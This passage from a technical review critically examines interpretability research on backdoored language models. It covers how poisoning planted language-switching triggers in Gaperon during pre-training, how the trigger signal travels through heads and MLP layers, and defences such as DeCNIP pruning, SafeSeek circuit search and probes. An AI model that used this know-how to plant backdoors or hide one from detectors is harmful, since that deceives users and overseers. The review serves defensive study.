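Lelle ran a clean and a poisoned version of the model on the same 30 triggered inputs. He replaced the output of one type of matrix in the poisoned model with the clean model's values, in four consecutive layers at a time. Before any replacement, the attack worked on 22 of the 30 inputs. Replacing the output of $W_{\text{out}}$ in layers 18 to 21 of 28 reduced this to one, and replacing the output of $W_{\text{gate}}$ in layers 17 to 20 reduced it to three. For the attention matrix that determines what heads copy,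 the most effective four-layer replacement reduced it to 14.

Lelle's conclusion that this attention pathway is not causally involved is too strong, given the fall from 22 to 14. The comparison is also uneven, because replacing the output of $W_{\text{out}}$ overrides everything the MLP layer writes, while replacing the copied values does not change where the poisoned training makes the heads attend. A late MLP layer may also only convert a signal from earlier layers into the output, as the last MLP layer does with the French trigger in Gaperon-8B. The result comes from one pair of models, and Lelle lists repeating it with more models as the most important next step.

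The experiment again shows that the weights that change most are not necessarily the most important to the backdoor. Across a larger set of models, poisoning increased $W_{\text{gate}}$ by 2.91% and $W_{\text{out}}$ by 1.87%, but replacing the output of $W_{\text{out}}$ weakened the backdoor more.

### Weakening a thousandth of the neurons

An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, and a backdoor may depend on only a few of them. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) built a defence called DeCNIP on this idea in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. They tested it on backdoors that make chat models answer harmful requests, including two types that attackers write directly into the weights.

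DeCNIP first searches for strings of tokens that work as triggers. It then compares each neuron's average activation on harmful requests with such a trigger, $A_{\text{trig}}$, with its average on benign requests and harmful ones without a trigger, $A_{\text{norm}}$. A neuron here is one output of one of the three MLP matrices. If both averages are positive, the method selects the neuron when

$$A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{norm}}>\eta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{norm}}}{A_{\text{norm}}}>\lambda$$

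The threshold η was between 1 and 1.5, and λ was 0.25 or 0.5. For $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$, the method also selects neurons whose average changes sign by more than η. It then reduces the selected neurons' weights to a tenth of their size instead of deleting them.

The method selected between 0.04% and 0.13% of the neurons, depending on the model and the attack. It searches the MLP matrices in every layer, but the paper does not report whether the selected neurons are in early or late layers. The search does not cover attention, so it cannot show that MLP layers matter more than attention.

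Across five models and four attacks, the mean ASR fell from 65.18% to 2.52% on the original triggers. For the triggers DeCNIP found, the paper reports a mean of 2.90%, though its results for the individual attacks average about 3.4%. Skipping any one of the three matrices usually weakened the defence a little. Skipping $W_{\text{out}}$ weakened it most in all five models, which agrees with Lelle's result for the same matrix.

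For comparison, Li and colleagues tested PURE, the defence that prunes attention heads. The mean ASR was still 31.83% with PURE, and Llama-3.1 lost nearly all its ability to write code. But PURE was designed for classifiers such as BERT, so its failure is weak evidence that heads play no role in chat models' backdoors.

DeCNIP itself reduced the models' performance only slightly. The share of coding problems they solved fell by 0.5 to 2.9 percentage points on average. Conversation scores, on a ten-point scale, fell most in Llama-3.1, from 7.89 to 7.24. Results for one of the four backdoors show that the size of these losses depended heavily on whether the neurons kept some of their strength.

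| Strength left in the selected neurons | Llama-3.1, ASR | Llama-3.1, coding problems solved | Qwen3, ASR | Qwen3, coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.53% | 48.90% | 78.47% | 80.98% |
| 50% | 15.28% | 48.76% | 68.47% | 80.24% |
| 25% | 1.81% | 48.52% | 41.67% | 79.51% |
| 10% | 0.97% | 47.92% | 4.72% | 79.34% |
| 0% | 0.14% | 0.49% | 0.42% | 0.85% |

Deleting the neurons outright wiped out the models' coding ability, so the models must also need these neurons to process ordinary text. The selection rule may favour such neurons, because a neuron with large activations can more easily pass a fixed threshold like η.

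The neurons may also be ones the model generally uses to refuse or answer requests. The triggers that DeCNIP found were mostly gibberish and bore little resemblance to the originals, but they worked about as well. Weakening the neurons selected with them also stopped the original triggers from working. Both kinds of trigger may activate the same backdoor, or the gibberish might also have got past an unpoisoned model's refusals. The paper doesn't report running the search on the models before poisoning, which would help distinguish these explanations, or weakening an equal number of random neurons, which would show how much the selection matters.

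## One backdoor traced from trigger to output

Few studies follow a backdoor's signal from the trigger to the output. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, by Francis Kulumba and colleagues at the French research institute Inria, does this for the French trigger in Gaperon-8B. The paper gives good evidence that the signal passes from early attention heads through the residual stream to the last MLP layer. It gives weaker evidence on how much each component contributes and on whether the signal is really hidden in the middle layers.

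### The trigger and the test prompts

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They planted the triggers during pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text, because earlier researchers had poisoned models only in fine-tuning or in much shorter training runs. For each target language, they added 25,600 poisoned texts to the training data, each of which appeared once.

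The poisoned texts are in English until the trigger appears, often mid-sentence, and then continue in the other language. In an example that *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* reprints, a list of organisations invited to a meeting has "foundations" just before the trigger and "écoles" just after it. On 1,000 new documents, the 8B model switched to French 98.9% of the time and to German 98.3%. The smallest model switched 91.2% and 89.6% of the time.

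The French trigger is "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", which the model splits into nine tokens, three per word. Kulumba and colleagues appended the trigger to 100 English passages from the pre-training data. They compared these prompts with the same passages without a trigger, and with the passages followed by the nine tokens in random order.

The median logit difference between French and English tokens was +5.5 with the real trigger but −0.5 with the scrambled version, close to the −0.7 with no trigger. French scored higher than English on 98% of prompts with the real trigger and 12% of those with the scrambled one.

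Most of the study's percentages are shares of the 6.4-point gap in logit difference between triggered runs and runs in which random noise replaced the trigger's embeddings. A component that recovers 3% of this gap raises the logit difference by about 0.2.

### Gathering the trigger at the last position

Kulumba and colleagues tested when the signal reaches the last position by restoring the residual stream there to its triggered value, one layer at a time, in an otherwise corrupted run. Recovery across the layers, numbered 0 to 31, followed an S-shaped curve that was steepest at layers 4 and 5, and they concluded that the signal arrives in layers 3 to 7. When they restored all nine trigger positions instead of just the last, recovery was about 100% from layer 0, so the information was in the tokens from the start and only had to move to the last position.

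They then restored the output of each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately. The strongest head, in layer 5, recovered 2% to 3% of the gap, and the top ten heads accounted for 20% to 25%. With a scrambled trigger, every head had an effect close to zero, so these heads respond to the order of the tokens as well as the tokens themselves.

About three-quarters of the effect is still unassigned. Some of it may belong to weaker heads, or to heads in layers that the researchers did not examine head by head. Layer 0 is a likely candidate, because layers 0 and 17 proved critical when Kulumba and colleagues stopped the heads in one layer at a time from reading the trigger's positions.

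The heads may also depend on one another. A head in layer 5 can pass on little of the trigger if the earlier heads that supply its input are still receiving noise. Restoring heads one at a time tends to miss this AND arrangement. Restoring all ten together would show whether they recover much more than the sum of their separate effects.

### Noise or ordinary words

The choice of noise also affected where the signal seemed to form. Zhang and Nanda (2023) had warned in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that using random noise can identify different components than using replacement words. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP layers that recall facts stood out two to five times as strongly with noise as with replacement words. They suspected that noise disrupts more than the information under study because it gives the model inputs unlike any it normally receives, and recommended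 replacing tokens with similar ones.

Kulumba and colleagues read 10 outputs from Gaperon and found that noise had produced repeated characters, code fragments or similar junk text in 6 of them. They therefore repeated some measurements on 30 prompts, replacing the trigger's tokens with common English words such as "the" and "of".

| Measurement | Random noise | Common English words |
|---|---|---|
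| Median logit difference of the corrupted run | −0.9 | −2.4 |
| Recovery, last position restored at layer 3 | 1% | 47% |
| Recovery, last position restored at layers 7, 15 and 31 | close to the other method | within about 3 points |
| Mitigation, last position corrupted | over 100% | about 95% |

The different baselines can't explain the result at layer 3. A one-unit increase in the logit difference is about 16% of the gap with noise and 13% with English words, so switching from noise to English words would slightly lower the recovery. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the difference to noise at the other trigger positions, which later heads read and pass on, corrupting the signal even after the last position has been restored.

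If that is right, the higher figure is more reliable, and the signal forms earlier than the noise experiments suggest. In the runs with English words, only the restored position had any trace of the trigger, so it must have held enough information by layer 3 to recover 47% of the gap.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* suggests that the trigger's representation forms in earlier layers. Théo Lasnier and colleagues compared the real trigger with ten fake Latin ones that had the same number of tokens in each word. This is a stricter control than English words, because a component that responds to Latin in general will also respond to the fake triggers. In the 8B model, the trigger's representation settled at the last trigger token within the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the layers, or by about layer 4.

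Kulumba and colleagues state that all their structural findings, including the steep rise at layers 4 and 5, hold for both kinds of corruption. But they repeated the measurement only at layers 3, 5, 7, 15 and 31, which is too few to locate the steepest part of the curve. They also did not repeat the single-head tests, so the finding that no head exceeds about 3% comes entirely from tests with noise, which understated the recovery at layer 3 by nearly half.

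### How the words combine

Scrambling the tokens stops the trigger from working, but rearranging whole words mostly doesn't. Kulumba and colleagues tested all six orders of the three words, here called A, B and C, keeping the tokens within each word in place. The last column shows how many of the three pairs (A before B, B before C, A before C) remain in their original order.

| Word order | Switches to French | Pairs in original order |
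|---|---|---|
| A B C | 98.9% | 3 |
| B A C | 96.6% | 2 |
| A C B | 96.2% | 2 |
| C A B | 96.4% | 1 |
| B C A | 96.4% | 1 |
| C B A | 69.8% | 0 |

The researchers suggest that the early heads first combine the tokens of each word, which must be in the right order, and then add the three words together at the last position. The order of the words hardly matters because a sum is the same in any order. The attention weights loosely fit this explanation. In layers 3 and 4, the last position attends most to the final four trigger tokens, which are the end of the second word and all of the third.

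A plain sum can't explain why the reversed order gives a different result, though, because it predicts the same result for all six orders. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that reversal puts the words in positions that later heads aren't tuned to. Starting with C or ending with A doesn't seem to be the problem by itself, because C A B and B C A both work. Only the reversed trigger has no pair of words in their original order. Perhaps the heads also detect the words' relative order, and one correctly ordered pair is enough on most prompts.

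The success rate counts each attempt only as a success or a failure, so it could also hide large differences in signal between the original order and the four orders that succeeded about 96% of the time. Logit differences for each order would show them. Every version contained all three words, so the test doesn't show whether two would have been enough.

### The signal in the middle layers

Kulumba and colleagues report that no component in layers 8 to 30 adds to the signal. When they restored the output of a single MLP layer between layers 5 and 30, the logit difference fell by 5% to 20% of the gap. They attribute this drop to a mismatch between the restored output, which comes from a triggered run, and the corrupted run they inserted it into. That is plausible, but the same mismatch could hide a useful contribution, so the result is weak evidence that these layers add nothing.

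Other results count against the claim. The attention in layer 17 had a positive effect in the same study. Lasnier and colleagues found some of their strongest heads for the French trigger in layers 27 and 30, including three that also respond to ordinary French. But they measured the probability of a French continuation, which can rise noticeably while the logit gap closes only a little, so these heads may still contribute fairly little.

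Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at each layer on 30 pairs of English and French sentences to test whether the signal looks like French inside the model. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer. On triggered prompts, they put the probability of French near zero for most of the middle and late layers, especially layers 17 to 26, and near 1 at the very end. Yet corrupting the last position at any of these layers stopped the switch to French. The researchers concluded that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural French direction, so a defence that looks for signs of French would miss it.

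The probes may have detected the language of the prompt rather than the language of the coming output. They learned to recognise the language of a sentence that the model had just read. A triggered prompt is an English passage with three Latin words at the end, so "English" is a reasonable classification whatever language comes next. The probes might also classify an English request for a French translation as English. Antoun and colleagues later used translation requests as a control, but the circuit study did not.

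The claim that the signal is orthogonal to French has a more basic problem. To find the French direction at layer $\ell$, Kulumba and colleagues subtracted the stream for each English sentence from the stream for its French translation, averaged the 30 differences and scaled the result to length 1. They checked how well the differences agreed by averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$C_\ell=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\!\big(d^{(i)}_\ell,\,d^{(j)}_\ell\big),\qquad n=30$$

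where $d^{(i)}_\ell$ is the difference for sentence pair *i*. A value near 1 means that the pairs agree on a French direction, and a value near 0 means that they point in unrelated directions. Agreement was highest at layer 1, and the direction was meaningful only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is most hidden, the paper acknowledges that there is "no stable axis" for it to be orthogonal to.

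Scaling the average to length 1 makes even a meaningless direction look like a real one. If the 30 differences were unrelated and each had length 1, their average would have a length of only about $1/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.18, before scaling. Almost any signal would be nearly orthogonal to its direction, because the cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016.

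The experiment shows that probes for the language of a text can miss this backdoor. But Antoun and colleagues found sparse autoencoder features in the residual stream at layer 15 that identify triggered prompts almost perfectly.

### The last MLP layer and layer 17

Restoring the output of the last MLP layer recovered 62% of the gap (standard deviation 8 points across prompts), far more than restoring any other component. Only the rescaling step and the final matrix come after this layer, so 62% is nearly its true share of the final score. The remaining 38% or so must come mainly from what is already in the residual stream before this layer adds its output. The model therefore shifts somewhat toward French before that point, even though the probes barely detect it.

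The next largest effect, 22%, came from the attention in layer 17, but it varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 points. Kulumba and colleagues switched off this layer's attention output and also disabled its heads individually, but neither had enough effect to confirm its role. They suspect that the layer's attention matters only for some prompts.

They also add the two figures to get 84% and assign the other 16% to smaller contributions and interactions. This sum isn't meaningful, because components that act one after another can each recover the same part of the signal. Adding the 20% to 25% from the top ten early heads would bring the total above 100%, and then adding the negative effects of MLP layers 5 to 30 would bring it below zero.

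### How much of the bottleneck the test builds in

Kulumba and colleagues call the last position a serial bottleneck because the whole signal seems to pass through it. They ran the model on triggered prompts and replaced the stream at that position with its noise-corrupted version, one layer at a time. Mitigation exceeded 100% at every layer, meaning the logit difference fell below its level in the fully corrupted run. From layer 28 on, corrupting the other eight trigger positions together had almost no effect. They concluded that no parallel pathway runs through other positions.

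Much of this follows from how a transformer predicts the next token. It computes the prediction from the stream at the last position, so replacing that stream after the last layer removes the effect of any trigger, however the backdoor works. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, saw a similar effect when they traced how GPT-2 XL completes statements of fact, such as where the Space Needle is. They called the strong effects at the last position in late layers "unsurprising". Their new finding was a separate effect in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also treats the late effect as expected, because the prediction is read out there.

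In a factual prompt, other words usually separate the subject from the end, so a researcher can tell the effect of recognising the subject from the effect of predicting the next token. The Gaperon prompts end with the trigger, so the model recognises the trigger and predicts the next token at the same position. The earliest layers are also uninformative because corrupting the last position before the attention heads have gathered information from earlier positions amounts to deleting the trigger's final token.

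The test is most informative in the middle layers, where later heads could in principle reread the earlier trigger tokens and rebuild the signal. The switch to French still fails, so they evidently don't rebuild enough of it. But the corruption also erases everything else at the last position, and the researchers found that it could produce nonsense whether they used noise or English words. Swapping in the residual stream from a scrambled prompt would be a cleaner test, because it would keep the English context and remove mainly the trigger's signal.

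A blocking experiment leaves some doubt about the single path. When Kulumba and colleagues stopped heads from reading the trigger's positions only in the late layers, nothing changed. As they extended the block to earlier layers, the signal weakened gradually until the block reached layer 17. If the last position had the complete signal by layer 7, later heads shouldn't need the other trigger tokens. They may still read some information from those tokens, or they may be reading the last position, which is also one of the blocked trigger positions. Blocking only the first eight positions would distinguish these explanations.

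The position of the bottleneck may also reflect the training texts, in which French started right after the trigger. The model had to predict a French word at that point, so gathering the signal there was useful. Adding a few English words after the trigger in the test prompts would show whether the signal stays at the last trigger token or moves to the end of the prompt. Even within this model family, the signal does not always reach the last trigger token early. In the smallest Gaperon model, Lasnier and colleagues found that the German trigger's representation forms at an intermediate token and moves to the last trigger token only around layer 12.

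### One trigger in one model

Kulumba and colleagues caution that their results come from one model, one trigger and one kind of backdoor. Backdoors may work differently if they have single-token or context-dependent triggers, produce harmful outputs, or come from fine-tuning. The layers involved could also differ in the smaller and larger Gaperon models. The researchers did not measure how much corrupting the last position harms the model's ordinary French, so the bottleneck is not yet a practical place to remove the backdoor.

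They also tried to trace the German trigger in the same model, but the patching results were too noisy to interpret. They suggest this is because the model knows too little German, which made up less than 1% of its training text. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the trigger's 98.3% success rate. Lasnier and colleagues used fake Latin triggers instead of noise and found that the German trigger forms as early and as clearly as the French one in the 8B model. The problem may therefore be the method of corruption or the choice of German tokens rather than the backdoor.

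## Whether backdoors reuse a model's existing circuits

If a model already writes French, training a backdoor that makes it answer in French could connect the trigger to the components that normally produce French, or it could build a separate mechanism. Two papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier and colleagues conclude that Gaperon's triggers take over attention heads that already encode the output language. *SafeSeek* reports sparse backdoor circuits that are separate from the model's normal abilities. Whether a backdoor reuses existing circuits affects how easily a defender could remove it.

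### Heads shared with ordinary French and German

Lasnier and colleagues ranked the attention heads in the 1B, 8B and 24B Gaperon models in two ways. They split each of 1,000 English web passages into an opening of 20 to 100 words and a continuation, and used another language model to translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

To find trigger heads, they ran the model on an English opening followed by either the real trigger or a fake Latin one. To find language heads, they left out the trigger and compared an opening in the target language with an English one. In both set-ups, they measured the log probability of *y*, the first token of the continuation in the target language. They then replaced one head's output in the corrupted run (the one with the fake trigger or the English opening) with its average from the other condition. The head's score is

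$$\Delta_h=\log p\big(y\mid \tilde x,\;a_h\leftarrow\bar a_h\big)-\log p\big(y\mid\tilde x\big)$$

where $\tilde x$ is the corrupted prompt and $\bar a_h$ is the average output of head *h* in the other condition. Trigger heads therefore carry the difference between a real and a fake trigger, and language heads carry the difference between, say, a French and an English opening.

The researchers took the top ten heads from each ranking and measured their overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If the lists share *x* heads, the index is

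$$J=\frac{x}{20-x}$$

Across the three models, the overlap between a trigger's heads and those of its language ranged from 0.18 (three shared heads) to 0.43 (six). In the 8B model, the two sets shared five heads for French and six for German.

Chance would produce almost no overlap. The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share 0.1 heads on average. For all three models, the expected index is below 0.01, and the probability that two random lists share five or more heads is below one in a million.

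This baseline assumes that every head is equally likely to appear on the list, but the trigger heads in the 8B model are mostly in the upper third of the network. Drawing both lists from only that third would raise the expected overlap to about 0.3 heads, still far below five, so depth alone can't explain the overlap.

The choice of output may explain more of the overlap. Both rankings score a head higher for making the same French word more likely, so a late head that promotes French words could appear in both lists regardless of how the model recognised the trigger. The overlap is good evidence that the trigger and ordinary French use some of the same components near the output, but we can learn little from it about how the model recognises the trigger, because an ordinary French opening doesn't contain one.

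Italian and Spanish serve as a control because Gaperon has no triggers for them. The heads for these two languages largely match those for French and German, so the shared heads are unlikely to be a by-product of the poisoning. The triggers also share three of their top ten heads with each other in the 1B model, five in the 8B and six in the 24B.

Lasnier and colleagues also checked whether a shared head produces similar output after a trigger and after an ordinary opening in the same language. For the most strongly shared head in each model, the cosine similarity between its average outputs in the two cases was between 0.13 and 0.80. Comparisons between French and German gave values closer to zero.

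For French in the 8B model, the cosine similarity was 0.37, so only about 14% (0.37²) of one vector's squared length lies along the other. This head responds to the trigger partly as it would to French, but most of its output is different.

### Removing the shared heads

The researchers then removed the shared heads and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads. For German, removing the shared heads raised perplexity more than removing random ones, both with the trigger and after an ordinary German opening. The extra increase ranged from about 0.2 to 50 across models. For French, removing the shared heads had no significant effect in the 8B and 24B models.

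Lasnier and colleagues attribute this difference to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models several ways to produce it. If so, the shared heads can help produce French without being necessary for it. In their limitations section, they raise nearly the opposite possibility, that the heads are necessary but not sufficient.

Perplexity may also understate the effect because the researchers averaged it over the whole continuation. After the first few words, the model can infer the language from the French text already there, so a head that mattered only for the first word would hardly change the average. The same measure did show an effect in German, though, so averaging is probably not the whole explanation.

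### Weak early heads and strong late heads

The description of these heads as localised may be compatible with the circuit study of the same 8B model, in which Kulumba and colleagues found only weak contributions from individual heads. They tested single heads only in layers 3 to 6, while the strongest heads shared by the French trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30. Many weak heads could gather the signal early, and a few stronger ones could act on it later. The early heads could easily be too weak individually to appear in a top-ten list, even if the backdoor needs them as a group.

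This explains why the two studies found heads in different places, but it doesn't show how much the late heads contribute. When Kulumba and colleagues patched whole attention layers, layer 17 had the largest effect, and neither layer 27 nor layer 30 stood out.

The studies' different measures may explain some of this. Doubling the probability of a French word raises its log probability by 0.7. If the same patch raised the French logits by 0.7 and left the English ones unchanged, it would close only about 11% of the 6.4-point gap in the circuit study.

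The studies do agree on layer 17. One of its heads is among those that responded to both the French and German triggers in the 8B model. The layer's role is still unclear.

Kulumba and colleagues also state that the last MLP layer processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French alike, which they say confirms the head-overlap result. However, they used ordinary French only as a reference for the geometry of the activations and did not patch this layer on French prompts. Some sharing at this depth is likely in any case, because all French output passes through the same final matrix.

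### How SafeSeek searches for a circuit

Instead of scoring components one at a time, *SafeSeek* trains a set of on/off switches. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA to have one of three backdoors: a fixed refusal, a jailbreak or a wrong label. They then attached a switch to every "neuron", which in this study means a single output of any weight matrix in the attention or MLP layers. Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.4 million such outputs. Each switch multiplies its neuron's output by 1 or 0:

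$$m_u=\sigma(z_u),\qquad \hat m_u=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m_u>0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Training adjusts $z_u$ and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A step from 0 to 1 has no useful slope for training to follow, so the method uses the exact 0 or 1 when running the model but treats the step as smooth when calculating how to change $z_u$. This is called a straight-through estimator.

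The search trains two sets of switches together on 100 examples. One defines a large "clean subgraph" *G*, which should answer normally with or without the trigger. The other defines a small "backdoor circuit" *C*, which should produce the attacker's output when the trigger is present. With *x* for an ordinary prompt, $x^{*}$ for the same prompt with the trigger, *y* for the normal answer and $y'$ for the attacker's, the search minimises

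$$\underbrace{\ell(G(x),y)+\ell(G(x^{*}),y)}_{\text{clean subgraph}}\;+\;\underbrace{\ell(C(x^{*}),y')-\ell(C(x),y)}_{\text{backdoor circuit}}\;+\;\sum_u\Big[m^{G}_u m^{C}_u+0.5\,(1-m^{G}_u)+5\,m^{C}_u\Big]$$

where ℓ measures how far an output is from its target. The last sum penalises units that belong to both parts, units missing from *G* and units included in *C*.

*SafeSeek* presents the backdoor circuit's failure to do anything except produce the backdoor behaviour as evidence that malicious and benign behaviour are separate. But the minus sign in the search's training objective rewards the circuit for getting ordinary prompts wrong, so the search was trained to produce that failure.

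For the refusal backdoor, the resulting circuit leaves out 98.3% of the neurons in Llama and 93.2% in Qwen, and still has an attack success rate of 100%. The researchers also ran the clean subgraph, which leaves out only 0.42% of Llama's neurons. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% on prompts like those used in training, and to 0.4% on a different dataset. In Qwen, leaving out 0.18% of the neurons lowered the rate from 98.8% to 1.2%.

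### The circuit lies inside the clean subgraph

*SafeSeek* measures how separate the backdoor circuit is from the clean subgraph by counting the neurons they share. These neurons make up 1.70% of all neurons in Llama and 6.75% in Qwen, an overlap the paper interprets as minimal. But they include almost all of the neurons in the backdoor circuit.

| Refusal backdoor | Llama-3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
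| Neurons in the backdoor circuit | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Neurons in both the circuit and the clean subgraph | 1.70% | 6.75% |
| Neurons left out of the clean subgraph | 0.42% | 0.18% |

Even a randomly chosen circuit would overlap this much, because the clean subgraph contains nearly every neuron. A separate circuit would have almost no overlap.

The search penalty slightly favored leaving backdoor-circuit neurons out of the clean subgraph. Keeping one in adds 1 to the penalty, while leaving it out adds only 0.5. Nearly all of these neurons stayed in anyway, either because normal answers depended on them or because the difference in penalty was too small to remove them. The first explanation would support reuse.

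The paper also treats the 0.42% of neurons whose removal stops Llama's backdoor as the same circuit as the 1.7% that can produce it alone. The two sets must be almost entirely different, because nearly all of the 1.7% remain in the clean subgraph. That subgraph doesn't refuse, even though it contains neurons that can produce the refusal alone. The behavior of those neurons in isolation is therefore a poor guide to their behavior alongside the rest of the model.

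### Whether the search finds a circuit or creates one

Training switches that turn off parts of a model can give it a behaviour it didn't have. In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) kept the pretrained weights of BERT and two related models fixed and learned only which weights to switch off. This worked about as well as fine-tuning on a range of language tasks. *SafeSeek* has fewer choices because it switches off whole outputs rather than single weights, but it still fits over a million switches to 100 examples.

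Its jailbreak results suggest that something similar happened. The isolated circuits had an ASR of 100% in both models, while the full backdoored models reached only 90.6% in Llama and 85.6% in Qwen. A circuit can outperform the full model if the search removed components that worked against the attack, but then it no longer shows how the model normally produces the behaviour.

A direct test would be to run the same search on the models before poisoning. If it found an equally small circuit that produced refusals whenever the trigger phrase appeared, the circuit found in the poisoned models would not be evidence of where the backdoor was. *SafeSeek* doesn't report this control.

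The removal results are stronger evidence, because the complete model has the backdoor and a small change stops it. The effect usually carried over to another dataset, although the wrong-label backdoor in Llama still worked 30.1% of the time there. Removal also made the model give useful answers again. The overlap in wording between Llama's triggered replies and the reference answers rose from 2.9% to 52.7%, so the low attack success rate doesn't just reflect refusals in different words.

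Even so, the removal results don't identify a single location for the backdoor. The researchers repeated the search for Llama's refusal backdoor with different types of unit. The backdoored model solved 72.5% of a set of school maths problems before any removal.

| Units the search could remove | Attention heads removed | Neurons removed | ASR | ASR on a different dataset | Maths problems solved |
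|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | – | 0.42% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 72.0% |
| Attention heads | 3.61% | – | 6.6% | 14.4% | 72.9% |
| Attention heads and MLP neurons | 1.37% | 0.59% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 65.1% |

The search over heads stopped most of the attacks by removing about 37 heads. In Llama-2, removing the 32 top-ranked heads left the 2024 refusal mostly intact. The models and backdoors differ, but the method of selecting heads may also affect how sparse a backdoor looks, because trained switches can find a group of heads that work together. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that trained switches produced much smaller circuits than ranking components by their estimated effect.

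Removing only a few units doesn't guarantee a precise intervention either. When *SafeSeek* left out the straight-through estimator, the search removed only 0.10% of Llama's neurons and the ASR was again zero, but the model could no longer solve any of the maths problems.

### Two different kinds of backdoor

The two papers also studied very different backdoors. Gaperon learned its triggers during pre-training, while it was learning French and German from the rest of the text. *SafeSeek* used LoRA to add backdoors to models that were already trained, with 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. LoRA makes only a limited change to existing weights, so one might expect these backdoors to rely on existing circuits at least as much as Gaperon's do.

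Lasnier and colleagues studied a backdoor that switches the model's output language, so they could compare the attention heads involved in processing the trigger with those involved in processing natural French. They leave open whether harmful backdoors use existing components in the same way.

*SafeSeek* also searched the unpoisoned Llama for the components behind its normal refusal of harmful requests. Removing these components, which made up 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the MLP neurons, raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0.8% to 96.9%. A refusal backdoor might activate these components, and a jailbreak backdoor might suppress them. The paper does not compare the refusal components with the backdoor circuits, although this would test reuse more directly than measuring the overlap with a subgraph that contains almost the whole model.

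### What a defender would have to remove

If a backdoor reuses language heads, deleting those heads is a poor defence. In Gaperon, deleting them would damage ordinary German and might not stop the French trigger. Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring such heads instead. They also warn that detectors based on unusual activations could miss a backdoor that works through the model's normal components.

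A separate circuit would be easier to cut out. Doing so in *SafeSeek* preserved most general ability, although the paper claims it preserved all of it. For Llama's refusal backdoor, the score on a general knowledge test fell from 68.8% to 67.2%. On ordinary prompts like those in the fine-tuning set, the overlap in wording with the reference answers fell from 80.2% to 72.1%.

A backdoor that reuses existing components can also be removed with little damage to the model's other abilities. Suppose one group of components recognises the trigger and passes a signal to the components the model normally uses to produce French. Removing the first group would stop the backdoor and leave the model's French intact. Antoun and colleagues describe Gaperon in roughly these terms. They use "hijack" to mean that the trigger redirects existing language components, but they also found separate features for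 detecting the trigger, carrying its signal and tracking the output language. On this view, the best place to intervene is before the signal reaches the shared components.

Finding that place is harder without the trigger. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent backdoors by suppressing a few sparse features during fine-tuning, without using the target trigger or any poisoned examples. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced the ASR of a jailbreak backdoor from 95% to 3.03%. Refusal backdoors were harder to suppress, probably because they overlap with the model's standard safety and instruction-following mechanisms. *SafeSeek* removed its refusal backdoors almost completely, but its search used the trigger and examples of the normal answers.

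More than one part of a model may detect the trigger. Khilar found that a backdoor in a small 32-layer model depended on the first eight layers as a group, but not on any particular block of four layers. A defender who removed one trigger-specific part could therefore leave others that do the same job.

Retraining can avoid the need to choose what to remove. *SafeSeek* fine-tuned only the backdoor circuit, about 2% of Llama's parameters, and reduced the attack success rate to zero. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, which did not use the circuit's location, also reduced it to zero and left the model about equally good at maths.

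## Backdoor signals as directions and sparse features

Searching for responsible heads or neurons assumes that the backdoor divides up along the same lines as the model's architecture. Several studies instead take the basic unit to be a direction in the residual stream. For a direction *u* of length 1, the strength of the signal after layer *L* is

$$u\cdot h_L = u\cdot h_0+\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_j u\cdot a_{ij}+u\cdot m_i\Big)$$

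which adds up everything that the heads and MLP layers have written along *u*. If 40 components each write half a unit, the stream ends up with 20 units. Removing one component leaves 19.5, while subtracting the part of the stream along *u* removes all 20, as may have happened with the vector that Yu and colleagues built from 32 heads.

Anthropic's 2024 sleeper-agent probes were an early use of this idea. The researchers built them without examples of the trigger, by taking the difference between the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. Some random directions worked nearly as well, so triggering prompts must have differed from others along very many directions. Other backdoored models also show strong signals. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), detectors that read a language model's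 activations exceeded an AUROC of 0.94 on a simple trigger after 4,096 training samples. Later studies also tried removing such a direction to test whether the model uses it.

### Removing a direction from a vision transformer

The broadest test comes from image classifiers. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and treats each one as a token. An extra classification token gathers information from the patches, and the model reads its answer from there. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied published backdoored models with 12 layers. They passed each image through the model with and without the trigger and averaged the differences at layer $\ell$:

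$$r^{\ell}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(h^{\ell}(x_k^{*})-h^{\ell}(x_k)\big)$$

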